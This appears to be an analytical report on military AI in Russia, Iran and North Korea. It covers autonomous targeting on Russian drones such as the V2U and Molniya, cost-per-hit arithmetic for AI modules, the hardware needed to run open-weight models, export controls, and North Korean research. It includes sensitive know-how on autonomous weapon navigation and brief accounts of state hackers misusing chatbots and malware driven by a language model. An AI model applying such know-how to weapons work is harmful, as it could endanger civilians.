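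According to reports collected by CSIS, ZALA has retrained its neural networks on more and better images, and the improved Lancet can supposedly aim at weak points on particular vehicles. ZALA also says Lancets have hit fast targets, including a Ukrainian Magura V7 sea drone that reportedly carried American anti-aircraft missiles. Ukrainian technical specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the Lancet manoeuvred as if a pilot were flying it to the end. Both claims rest on video, which is weak evidence of what software was running.

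Better evidence comes from an interview with a Lancet operator, who said that in the final approach he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, the software on ZALA's civilian drones that marks faults on energy installations, fires and flood boundaries in live video, and concluded that the military drones probably run the same software. The near-identical names make this plausible, but ZALA describes IRRA as a program that finds and labels things. Steering a diving aircraft into a target is a separate task, so the two products probably share their recognition code at most.

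It is also unclear how well the feature works. Lancets had trouble with automatic lock-on in late 2023 and early 2024, and in February 2024 Western experts questioned whether the drones could recognise objects reliably. The published videos showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed a Lancet attacking a camouflaged target. The cautious reading is that an operator chooses the target and software sometimes finishes the attack.

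While the Lancet's software was performing poorly, Russian developers also tried a much simpler way to avoid jamming, which was to control drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them instead of by radio. These drones troubled Ukrainian forces from mid-2024, and developers on both sides put more effort into them than into machine vision. However, the cable's weight reduces the explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight, and the drone cannot fly farther than the length of the cable.

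### The Molniya

Russian forces first used the Molniya, the volunteers' winged drone of foam and plywood, around May 2024. The first model carried a few kilograms for 30 to 40 km. The Molniya-2 has two engines and flies up to 80 km. The longest cable that Russian military bloggers have claimed for it is half that length, so the Molniyas that fly with cables make shorter attacks.

According to CSIS, the Molniya has a basic homing system that takes over once the operator has locked onto a target. The software tracks a moving object that stands out from its background and corrects the drone's course, even if the radio link is lost. It does not identify the object as a tank or a van, so if the operator mistakes a wooden decoy for a real target, the drone will still home in on it.

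In October 2025 Beskrestnov said that intercepted video showed automatic lock-on working on winged drones like the Molniya. This was Ukraine's first public evidence of the technology on such drones, though similar systems had appeared on pilot-flown drones in early 2024. AIN reports that Russia uses a module called Susanin, roughly in the class of a Raspberry Pi, or systems built around it, for visual navigation on the Molniya and on two jet-powered drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5.

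It is less clear when lock-on became standard. CSIS wrote in April 2026 that every Molniya variant then in mass production had basic AI functions by default. Six months earlier, Beskrestnov had treated lock-on as new on winged drones, so many of the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2s that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025 may have flown without it. He later said that automatic lock-on was becoming standard on both rotary and winged Russian drones, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso.

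Belousov, the defence minister, told war correspondents in June 2026 that AI in Russian drones locks onto targets automatically and helps with navigation, according to Vedomosti's *Белоусов* (2026). This describes the mass-produced Molniya well but omits a version then under test. Ukrainian specialists found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026, and concluded that these drones chose their targets without an operator, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that one of them killed three civilians on 6 July.

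### The V2U

Russia had already been flying a more ambitious drone, the V2U, for over a year. The DIU first noticed the V2U, whose maker is unknown, in September 2024 at a public event for the Tanker's Day holiday in Kazan. Its first known attack was in the Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By mid-May, Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in several sectors and training the software as it went.

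The V2U has a wingspan of 1.2 metres and carries a warhead of about 3 kg. The DIU puts its cruising speed at 60 km/h and its flight time at up to an hour. That implies a range of at most 60 km, which fits the lower of Beskrestnov's two estimates (40 to 60 km, and 80 km). A petrol version flies more than 100 km.

DIU specialists took recovered drones apart and published the contents on 9 June 2025. Beskrestnov inspected others. They found Chinese motors and batteries, a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive, a laser rangefinder pointing at the ground, and the Leetop board with its Jetson Orin. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) identifies the board as an A203, while CSIS and Long War Journal call it an A603. The difference matters little because the Jetson does the computing.

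Analysts have inferred the V2U's navigation methods mostly from these parts. The drive can hold pictures of the route, which the computer could compare with what the camera records. The laser repeatedly measures the drone's height above the ground as it flies level, and the heights and spacing of the ridges and valleys it passes over will match only one track on a stored relief map. Analysts at RUSI explained this second method in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* (2025). Neither method needs a satellite signal, and the drone has only one satellite-navigation module.

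The DIU says the V2U's key feature is its ability to search for and choose targets by itself. According to CSIS, it reportedly runs YOLOv5, a recognition network that anyone can download and that finds every object in an image in a single pass. The published version recognises everyday things such as cars and people, and developers retrain it on their own pictures to add new classes. CSIS also writes that the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and motion rather than by classifying them. That is hard to reconcile with the use of YOLOv5, which assigns every object a class, and the description suits the Molniya's tracker better.

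Nobody has published the list of classes the Russians trained the model on. Euromaidan Press describes stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet RT, reports that Beskrestnov said in September 2026 that Russian systems could recognise a soldier by his weapon and that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in putting neural networks into drones. RT has good reason to repeat praise from an enemy, and Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the Ukrainian government, has reason to press for more money for Ukraine's programme.

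The strongest evidence that no one controls the V2U in flight is that drones recovered in late 2025 had no communications link, which also meant there was no link to jam. Early V2Us carried a modem for the mobile phone network, with a Ukrainian SIM card, and an operator could fly them by video. CSIS reports that the drones recovered in June and July 2025 still had a modem, but that those from October and November had no modem or other external link. Beskrestnov counted at least three such drones, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*.

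A drone without a modem has no operator after launch, but it might simply fly to fixed coordinates, as a basic Shahed does. The lack of a modem, together with a camera, a Jetson computer and recognition software, makes it likely that the drone picks its own targets, but none of these alone would.

Russian engineers seem to build the V2U both with and without a modem. CSIS describes the removal of the modem as a clear move toward full autonomy, but in February 2026 Ukrainian specialists recovered a V2U with a Chinese mesh modem, which relays signals between drones so that an operator can control a distant one (Militarnyi, *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*). The engineers may want the link for reconnaissance flights, for collecting training footage or for keeping an operator in charge, but their reason is unclear from the wreckage.

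In the best-known V2U attack, in May 2025, seven of the drones struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov said they detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, circled, and dived. CSIS says the drones left their planned route to do this and takes the attack as evidence that a group of drones can choose targets together. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had phone modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven, and neither Beskrestnov nor CSIS explains how anyone outside Russia knows the planned route. Long War Journal, which is more cautious, notes that if the software did choose the targets, it may have confused civilian and military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers often drive them.

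There is even less evidence that V2Us recognise one another by their wings, which Russian crews paint in different colours. Beskrestnov thinks the drones use the colours to identify one another and keep formation, and CSIS repeats the idea as an inference it cannot confirm. Long War Journal points out that the early drones could have used their two-way phone link or Wi-Fi instead. The paint may also be for people, for example to help a launch crew match each drone with its mission. Ukrainian analysts have recovered V2U software and could look for a neural network trained on painted wings, but CSIS cites no such code and bases its account on images of drones in formation.

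Much of the public record on the V2U comes from the DIU and Beskrestnov, and Long War Journal, CSIS and the Ukrainian news sites largely repeat their findings. The DIU and Beskrestnov's lists of parts are reliable because they published photographs, but their accounts of how the drones behave in flight are harder to check.

The V2U is also nearly a counterexample to the Gillis' argument that difficult weapons spread slowly. The drones search for targets under jamming, and Russia launched about a thousand or more a month in the spring of 2025, if Beskrestnov's figure is right. However, an American company designed the hardest component and a Chinese company made the board beneath it, so Russia's contribution was mostly software and assembly.

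### Shaheds with cameras

In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists examined a Shahed-136 fitted with a camera and a Jetson Orin. The DIU's database lists the type as MS001. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that Major General Vladyslav Klochkov described it on LinkedIn as a "digital predator" that selects the most valuable target and strikes without outside commands. His parts list includes a thermal imager, a satellite antenna that resists false signals, and a radio modem. The modem suggests that the drone may still take outside commands, though Klochkov says it carries telemetry and links the drones in a swarm.

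Later use suggests that operators often steer these drones themselves. On 1 October 2025, Russian sources published footage of one hitting a moving locomotive at Bobrovytsia in the Chernihiv region. According to another study by the Institute for the Study of War, a Russian military blogger close to the Kremlin said that the drone sent thermal video to an operator, who followed the train over a radio link. Beskrestnov said such control works at ranges of up to 200 km. He thought its use was still limited and expected Russia to aim these drones at trains and heavy equipment rather than single vehicles.

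Russia has added the camera and operator link that Iran left out of its long-range drones. The Jetson may take over in the last seconds if the link fails, or it may pick targets itself. Militarnyi mentions both uses, and the hardware could support either.

### What a module adds to the price

The cheapest Jetson Orin on sale to the public is the Orin Nano Super developer kit. It has a module with 8 gigabytes of memory, a graphics processor and a six-core Arm processor, and a board that connects it to up to four cameras and other devices. Nvidia rates it at 67 trillion low-precision operations a second. The small version of YOLOv5 needs about 16.5 billion operations per image, or half a trillion a second for smooth video. Real programs run far below a chip's rated speed, but the kit still has much more computing power than the model needs.

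In December 2024 Nvidia cut the price of this kit from $499 to $249. At that price, fitting one to each of the 2,200 Molniya-2s reportedly launched in September 2025 would have cost $547,800, about as much as eleven Lancets at roughly $50,000 each. Russia launched about 400 Lancets that month, worth some $20 million.

This calculation is hypothetical and omits several factors. Most Molniyas that have lock-on probably use a cheaper board. Buyers in Russia pay intermediaries on top of the shop price. A drone also needs a decent camera, power for the module, and software trained on battlefield footage, though the software's cost per drone falls as more drones use it. Some drones would crash or be shot down before using the software.

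Nvidia raised the price to $399 in July 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*, which brings the total to about $878,000, or the price of between 17 and 18 Lancets. Observers blame the rising cost of memory chips. The 16-gigabyte Orin NX, the model in the Monochrome missile, went from $599 to $999 when bought by the thousand. In its *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026), JetsonHacks predicts that a successor to the Orin Nano, with about twice the performance, will arrive in the first half of 2027.

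For an engineer deciding whether to fit the module, the right comparison is the cost per hit with and without it, not the Lancet. The cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. If one $300 Molniya in five hits, each hit costs $1,500. A $249 module raises the price of each drone to $549, so the hit rate must rise from 20 to almost 37 percent to keep the cost per hit the same. For an expensive drone, a much smaller increase is enough.

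| Drone and its price | Rise in hit rate that pays for a $249 module | Same for a $399 module |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest Molniya, $300 | 83% | 133% |
| Molniya with better optics and satellite link, $5,000 | 5% | 8% |
| Geran-2, $30,000 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Lancet, $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The percentages are relative, so an 83 percent rise would increase a hit rate from 20 percent to 36.6 percent. They overstate the improvement needed for the cheapest drone, because a lost drone also wastes a warhead and a crew's time. Even so, they may help explain why the mass-produced Molniya has a simple tracker, while the Jetson has turned up in Shaheds and in drones meant to find their own targets.

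AIN argues that Russia can do without human control because its drones are cheap and numerous, and that even a 25 percent error rate would not matter. This holds for misses, since a commander can send more drones. But a drone can also hit the wrong target, and launching more drones increases the number of those errors.

### Workshops, schools and Rubicon

The volunteers who built the first Molniyas belonged to a loose network that Russians call the "people's VPK" (VPK is the Russian abbreviation for the defence industry). Small teams worked outside the official procurement system, talked directly to soldiers and changed the design quickly. When the state began to pay for mass production, it chose a firm called Sudoplatov to oversee the work. This method does not always succeed. Before that, in late 2023, the defence ministry had set up a training and production centre at the base of a volunteer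 battalion also called Sudoplatov, and the centre's drones were reportedly cheap, ineffective and easy to jam. CSIS notes that hundreds of similar garage projects never got the support the Molniya did, so its success is weak evidence of how the others will fare.

In 2022 the Russian army had no organised drone training, and many commanders whose experience came from earlier wars were slow to see the need for it. That year the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel, a group of engineers with a small school attached. It grew to include training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. Thousands of soldiers, reservists and civilians have taken its courses, which last two to three months. Students fly new equipment, so the engineers hear about faults early. In August 2025 Archangel began working with Kalashnikov to choose designs by independent inventors for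 mass production.

The defence ministry copied the model in August 2024, when it set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies. Rubicon took in experienced volunteer units. Its members fight in one sector, open a drone school there, and move on to the next. Ukrainian units noticed the change when Russian drones began to target antennas, satellite terminals and supply routes. In 2025 Russia created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and Rubicon is its best-known formation. Instructors at the Voin Center, which gives schoolchildren and students basic military training, also learn to use a machine-vision guidance tool called Ploshchad.

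Lock-on makes half-trained operators more useful, which matters to an army that sends some contract soldiers to the front after three weeks. In August 2025 an anonymous source in the Russian arms industry told the state news agency TASS that AI would cut one to two months from operators' training, a large part of an Archangel course. But the source was describing a system for controlling several drones at once, and the industry sells the software.

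The U.S. Army's December 2025 paper on AI cooperation among American adversaries says that Russian military culture resists innovation from below, which limits what Russia can do with AI. Its only source for this is a Radio Free Europe article about Russia falling behind in AI as the Chinese company DeepSeek rose. The claim may hold for language models, which need large budgets and data centres. It also fits the army of 2022, when volunteers sometimes had to work against the institution. By December 2025 it fitted drones much less well, because Rubicon had existed for sixteen months. Creating Rubicon was the kind of reorganisation that Horowitz's theory treats as the main hurdle to adopting a new weapon, and in Russia that reorganisation started outside the army.

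The resistance could return in the form of central control. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that the Kremlin was centralizing control over volunteer developers, keeping volunteer groups away from the front and limiting their fundraising. This could slow drone makers that depend on quick reports from soldiers. Central buying also has advantages. Ukrainian intelligence had heard of Russian talks with a Chinese factory over hundreds of thousands of mesh modems, a number Beskrestnov at first thought unrealistic. By February 2026 he was finding the modems on the V2U, the Molniya and the Shahed.

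## 2023 to 2026: Foreign language models and scarce computing power

A large language model can summarise reports, search archives, translate intercepted messages or write code, but it costs far more to train than the recognition software in a drone. A state that cannot afford the training can still use open-weight models, whose developers publish the finished parameters, or weights, for anyone to download from sites such as Hugging Face. The best known are Llama, from the American company Meta; Mistral, from the French company of the same name; and the Chinese models Qwen (Alibaba), DeepSeek and Kimi (Moonshot AI).

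A commercial chatbot runs on its maker's servers, so the company can read users' questions, refuse to answer them or close accounts. An open-weight model needs no internet connection, so an army can run it on its own closed network and use it with secret documents without the developer knowing.

Retrieval-augmented generation adapts such a model with the least computing power and leaves the model itself unchanged. A program searches a store of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. A model that was not trained on a Russian artillery manual can then answer questions from it. Engineers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on their own examples, such as a few thousand field reports paired with good summaries. They often freeze the original parameters and train a much smaller set of added ones, so a few chips are enough for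 a mid-sized model. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which summarises a Hugging Face survey, counts more than 170,000 models that people have built on Qwen alone.

### How far behind the open models are

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. That is the time since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model on public sale to reach Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

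Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. It put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how well a model does work it has never seen, which would include most military work.

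Even a ten-month gap between open and closed models is short by military standards. Russia's army took two years to move its tactical command software from an exercise to production, so its own procedures delay it more than relying on open models does.

### The hardware for one copy

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and both have 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company stores them in a four-bit format, or half a byte each:

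2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The format adds a shared scaling number for every 32 parameters, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The developers also keep some parts of the model at higher precision, so the actual file is 1.56 terabytes.

All of this has to fit in the chips' fast memory. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each word or part of a word it produces, but the set changes each time, so the chips must hold all of its parameters. They also need room for the text the model is processing. Nvidia's chips usually come in servers of eight.

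| Chip | Memory | Chips needed for the file alone | Eight-chip servers, with room to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 3 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 2 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 2 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 1 |

Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud-computing company, also says that eight B200-class chips with 192 GB each hold about 1.5 terabytes, barely enough for the model's weights. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports running K3.1 Pro on a single server with eight B300s.

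At $30,000 each, the chips for the three H100 servers would cost $720,000, about the price of 24 Geran-2 drones. Users can also compress the model further, though the loss of precision may make its answers worse. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most parameters in 2.5 bits, which reduces the total to roughly 0.9 terabytes and lets the model run on one server of eight H200s.

Smaller models need much less. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. In a four-bit format it takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a single gaming graphics card. A headquarters could run a model of that size on an ordinary workstation to summarise reports or search an archive.

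Holding the Kimi file on a drone would take about 98 Jetson Orin NX modules with 16 gigabytes each. The largest models will therefore stay on the ground, and a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use them.

### Running a model and training one

By the measure that Russia's AI strategy seems to use, the country started with computing capacity equal to about 1,800 H100s and aims for about 25,000 by 2030. At 24 chips a copy, that could run about 75 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at the start and about 1,000 in 2030. The Nvidia servers that reached Russia through India could run up to 400 more, though the real number is probably much lower. The $115 million that Iran announced for AI research would buy the chips for about 160 copies. These figures are upper limits, since many of Russia's older chips have less memory than an H100 and civilian users share the chips.

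Training takes far more. Outside analysts estimate that xAI, Elon Musk's company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision used in training, and real programs reach perhaps 40 percent of that. The run would therefore take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days.

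A data centre with 200,000 H100s would finish the training run in about ten weeks. Russia's target computing capacity for 2030 would take 19 months if used for nothing else, and its starting capacity would take 22 years. By 2030 the leading companies will be training much larger models.

A state that settles for a less advanced model needs less computing power. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is usually estimated to have taken 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would take about three weeks on Russia's target capacity. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 chips of a type slightly weaker than the H100. That figure leaves out the experiments and failed runs before the final training run. But it means that Russia already had roughly enough hardware for such a run, and that experienced engineers were probably scarcer. According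 to the U.S. Army paper on AI cooperation between American adversaries, sanctions, capital flight and an exodus of IT professionals have held Russia back.

### What Russia builds on foreign models

In the summaries of both its reports on Russian military AI, CSIS writes that Russian developers adapt Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use. The evidence in the reports is weaker than this claim and comes mostly from job advertisements. CSIS found in them that large Russian companies use domestic models such as Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, while startups and research groups prefer the foreign open-weight ones. More than a third of AI-related vacancies mentioned retrieval-augmented generation. Government bodies, banks and arms firms mostly run their models on their own servers, partly because of Russian data laws.

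CSIS expects the Russian armed forces to draw on the same civilian tools, most likely through engineers who adapt models informally to support the war. It found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the big Russian technology companies and the defence ministry, and no language tool that the Russian military had certified and was using. The forecast is reasonable, because Russian forces took up hikers' maps, gamers' chat software and volunteers' artillery programs in the same way. But while Russian military use of foreign language models is likely, few cases are documented, unlike the use of YOLO, which the V2U drone reportedly runs.

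Apart from the drones, the best-documented military AI is Platform-GNS, a Russian program for preparing data and for training, testing and installing neural networks. Users can do some of this work without writing code. State aviation institutes built the program and give it free to arms companies, defence ministry organisations and universities. One version, Avtomat, is for building networks that recognise ground targets from the air, and can install them on Russian processors. The developers planned to add support for large language models in 2025 and 2026.

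The defence ministry has also begun to collect training data systematically. In mid-2025 Defence Minister Belousov ordered a single database of enemy losses to drones. In August the staff of one army group showed him software that gathers operators' reports automatically and links each video to the pilot's personal number. Commanders can use it to check claims and follow each pilot's progress, and engineers can train recognition software on the footage. CSIS notes that the ministry's video of this visit was probably propaganda in part. If the system works as shown, it gives Russia a large, labelled record of attacks on Ukrainian equipment, which no foreign model contains.

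Putin's demand that defence rely on domestic AI need not stop the army from using foreign models. The draft AI law of March 2026 would require developers to build, train and run "sovereign" models inside Russia, which, read strictly, would exclude a fine-tuned Qwen. But the draft exempts defence, so the army could still use one, and even civilian users would have until September 2027 to comply.

### Chinese laboratories

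Russia's formal cooperation with China on AI is wide-ranging but shallow. Putin told Sberbank to work more closely with Chinese AI researchers, and the proposed work included an international journal. CSIS dates his instruction to January 2025, the U.S. Army paper to 2024. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, networks and AI chips, has worked with Russian universities and companies since 2014, and more closely since Washington restricted its access to American technology in 2019. In February 2024 Russian and Chinese officials said publicly that they had discussed doctrine for military AI. Russia also signed a memorandum on AI with Iran in 2025. Neither the research with Sberbank nor the Huawei projects have a proven link to weapons, and the U.S. Army paper calls Sberbank's military work a rumour.

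Russia needs no such agreements to get the models, since Chinese companies publish the weights for everyone. Cooperation could matter for hardware, though. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Huawei announced that Kimi K3.1 Pro would run on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems. A buyer who cannot get Nvidia servers could in principle run the best open-weight model on Chinese ones. But Chinese laboratories want those chips too. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model on them, and a Russian or Iranian customer would have to compete for what is left.

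### Commercial chatbots

People working for each of the three governments have used American chatbots despite the companies' bans. The companies know only about the users they catch, so their reports undercount this use. Most of the users they caught worked for hacking or propaganda units.

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Iranian group asked for help with code and deceptive emails. The North Korean group looked for experts on defence in Asia. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, the closest any of these three came to a battlefield subject.

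Google published a wider survey of misuse of its Gemini chatbot in January 2025. Iranian state hackers, from more than ten groups, used it most. They researched defence organisations and software flaws and wrote false messages. Iranian propagandists accounted for three-quarters of all use by influence operations. North Koreans used Gemini to write job applications for a scheme in which they work remotely for foreign companies under false identities and send the wages home. Russian hackers used it little, mainly to rewrite existing malicious code. Google concluded that Gemini helped these users work faster but had not given them new abilities.

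The gain can be larger for people with few skills. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans who could not write basic code or professional English had used its Claude model to pass technical interviews and then to do the work. These workers earn hard currency for the regime, and some have access to their employers' systems. Before chatbots, the regime had to train each one for years.

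Open-weight models offer a way around the account bans. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that it linked to Russian military intelligence. The program sent plain-language requests to a Qwen model on Hugging Face's servers, and the victim's computer ran the commands the model returned. Hugging Face could cut off that access but could not stop anyone from running a copy of the model on a Russian server. All these findings concern models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do more.

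### Which controls reach a model

Export controls can in principle cover software and technical information as well as machines. SIPRI explains that a licensing office can control software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, such as a missile. It can also control technical data, which could include a trained model, if that data is necessary for the listed item to reach its controlled performance. Most states also have a catch-all rule for unlisted goods, software and data meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

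General training algorithms have so many uses that they almost never meet these tests. A set of labelled tank pictures might, because someone selected and labelled them for a purpose. SIPRI notes that many arms companies label their own data, which makes the purpose easier to prove. Controlling such datasets does little to limit Russia, which has footage from its own battles.

A Western laboratory that sold a private model to an Iranian missile maker would break several rules. Most of these rules do not cover published weights, because the international standards generally exempt information in the public domain. Licensing does not work either, because an exporter applies to send a particular item to a particular customer, and a company that publishes its weights has no list of customers. The catch-all rule applies only if the exporter knows the end use, and the publisher does not. Even if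 every Western government changed its rules, Iran and Russia could still use the best open-weight models, which come from China. China does not recognise the renewed UN embargo on Iran, and Russia is not under a UN embargo.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule explicitly exempted open models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May before companies had to comply. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

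This leaves developers to choose what to publish. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That may slow a hacker, although someone with enough data and chips can train the skill back in. It makes no difference to a staff officer who wants help drafting orders and reports, because that takes the same abilities as other office work.

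### What the shortage of chips still costs

A published model still needs chips to run, and even its developer can run short of them. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A defence ministry with fewer chips would face the same limit if it gave such a model to every headquarters and also used it to analyse intercepted messages and drone video. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips, the number needed to serve many people at once at a reasonable speed. Three H100 servers can run it, but only for a small number of users.

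A shortage of chips also lowers the quality of a model's answers. K3 can work at low, high or maximum effort, and Moonshot obtained all its published scores at the maximum. At that setting the model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which takes more time on the chips. A user who is short of chips will choose a lower setting or a smaller model, and get worse results than the three-month lag suggests.

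The same applies to adapting a model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement over K3 to much more computing power in the later stages of training, across hundreds of kinds of task. On the company's own test of long programming jobs, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Fine-tuning on a few chips can teach a model the format of a Russian combat order, but it will not make the model much better at planning an attack.

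The three states also depend on companies they do not control. Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish K3, because other firms that host the model spread it further than Moonshot's own servers could. If that reason disappears, or Beijing decides that the best models are too valuable to give away, the three states will keep the models they have already downloaded but fall further behind with each new closed one.

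## 2023 to 2026: North Korea's attack drones and claims of AI

North Korea has the fewest chips of the three states, but its researchers publish work on machine learning. Their papers are better evidence of skill than state media because they describe methods and sometimes equipment. Hyuk Kim's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by 38 North, a Washington website about the country, traces this work to the 1990s. The government set up an AI research institute in 2013, and many universities have added AI programmes since 2018. In 2020 a North Korean company released two phones that it said could recognise faces, voices, fingerprints and text.

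### What the researchers have published

The most clearly military paper appeared in 2022 in the North Korean journal *Information Science*. In it, Ri Jong Hyok and Hwang Chol Hyon used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and gradually learns to repeat those that raise its score. Their agent fought simulated battles, and its score depended on whether it won, what share of its shells hit the enemy, and how much of the battle it survived. Over many battles, such scoring should favour an agent that holds its fire until a hit is likely and keeps out of danger.

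Hyuk Kim infers that the program was meant to simulate small artillery engagements. The article also cites a Chinese paper on simulated air combat whose lead author works at a military institution. However, the article does not describe the simulated battlefield, and its title includes the phrase "combat game", so the program may be closer to a computer game than to a planning tool. Hyuk Kim calls North Korea's simulations embryonic.

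A researcher with the same name as Ri published a paper in 2023 on transfer learning, a way of fine-tuning a trained model. Hyuk Kim warns that this method could turn a foreign model for spotting objects from the air into a military one. Russian developers seem to have done much the same with YOLOv5 in the V2U drone.

A second study by Hyuk Kim, 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), counted papers in an international database that might involve AI. North Korea had 161 between 2017 and 2023, which put it 145th of 160 countries. China had about 860,000. The count is rough because the search terms also picked up ordinary statistics papers and the database omits North Korea's own journals. The subjects included object detection, visual tracking and remote sensing, all useful in a drone. About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, although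 a UN resolution of November 2016 prohibits scientific cooperation with North Korea. The study found no sign that these collaborations had direct military uses.

A shortage of hardware affects North Korea's AI research. Daily NK's *North Korea releases details about development of real-time license plate recognition technology* describes a system that reads number plates on ordinary processors because "too few computers have GPUs installed". GPUs are the graphics processors on which most AI runs. The laboratories at Kim Il Sung University, among the best in the country, use the GTX 980, a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2014.

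Even that card is enough to train a small recognition model. It can do about 4.6 trillion calculations a second, of which a real program might achieve 30 percent, or 1.4 trillion. Training the small version of YOLOv5 takes about 50 billion calculations per image, roughly three times as many as running it. If engineers show the model 10,000 pictures a hundred times each, the run takes

1,000,000 × 50 billion ÷ 1.4 trillion ≈ 36,000 seconds, or ten hours.

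The same card would need about 460,000 years to train GPT-4, on the usual estimate of the computing that model used. Old hardware therefore prevents North Korea from building its own large language models, but it hardly affects software that recognises tanks.

South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a research centre tied to the country's intelligence service, reached a similar conclusion in November 2025 from recent North Korean papers. According to the Human Rights Foundation, the institute thinks the North has probably achieved working face recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and visual tracking on older chips. The papers also covered tracking several objects at once, and some of the researchers used an Nvidia "RTX 2700", according to crypto.news' *North Korea weaponizes banned GPU to steal more crypto*. Nvidia has never sold a gaming card with that number, so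 this is probably the RTX 2070 of 2018. According to Ground News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* (2026), a follow-up in June 2026 reported that the North uses older Nvidia cards and Qualcomm chips for military, surveillance and hacking work.

Stimson Center's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* reports that at least one kind of image recognition, face recognition, is in active use in the country. Image recognition is much easier with a fixed camera at a checkpoint than on a small drone, where the picture shakes, the target grows quickly in the frame and the computer has to run on a battery.

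### The drones in state media

North Korea's drone programme dates back to at least 2011, according to 38 North's *Current Status of North Korea’s Drone Program* (2025). In 2011 North Korea bought several American target drones, apparently from Syria. In 2014 South Korea found crashed North Korean drones near the border. They were simple winged aircraft, some apparently Chinese, that took photographs along a preset route.

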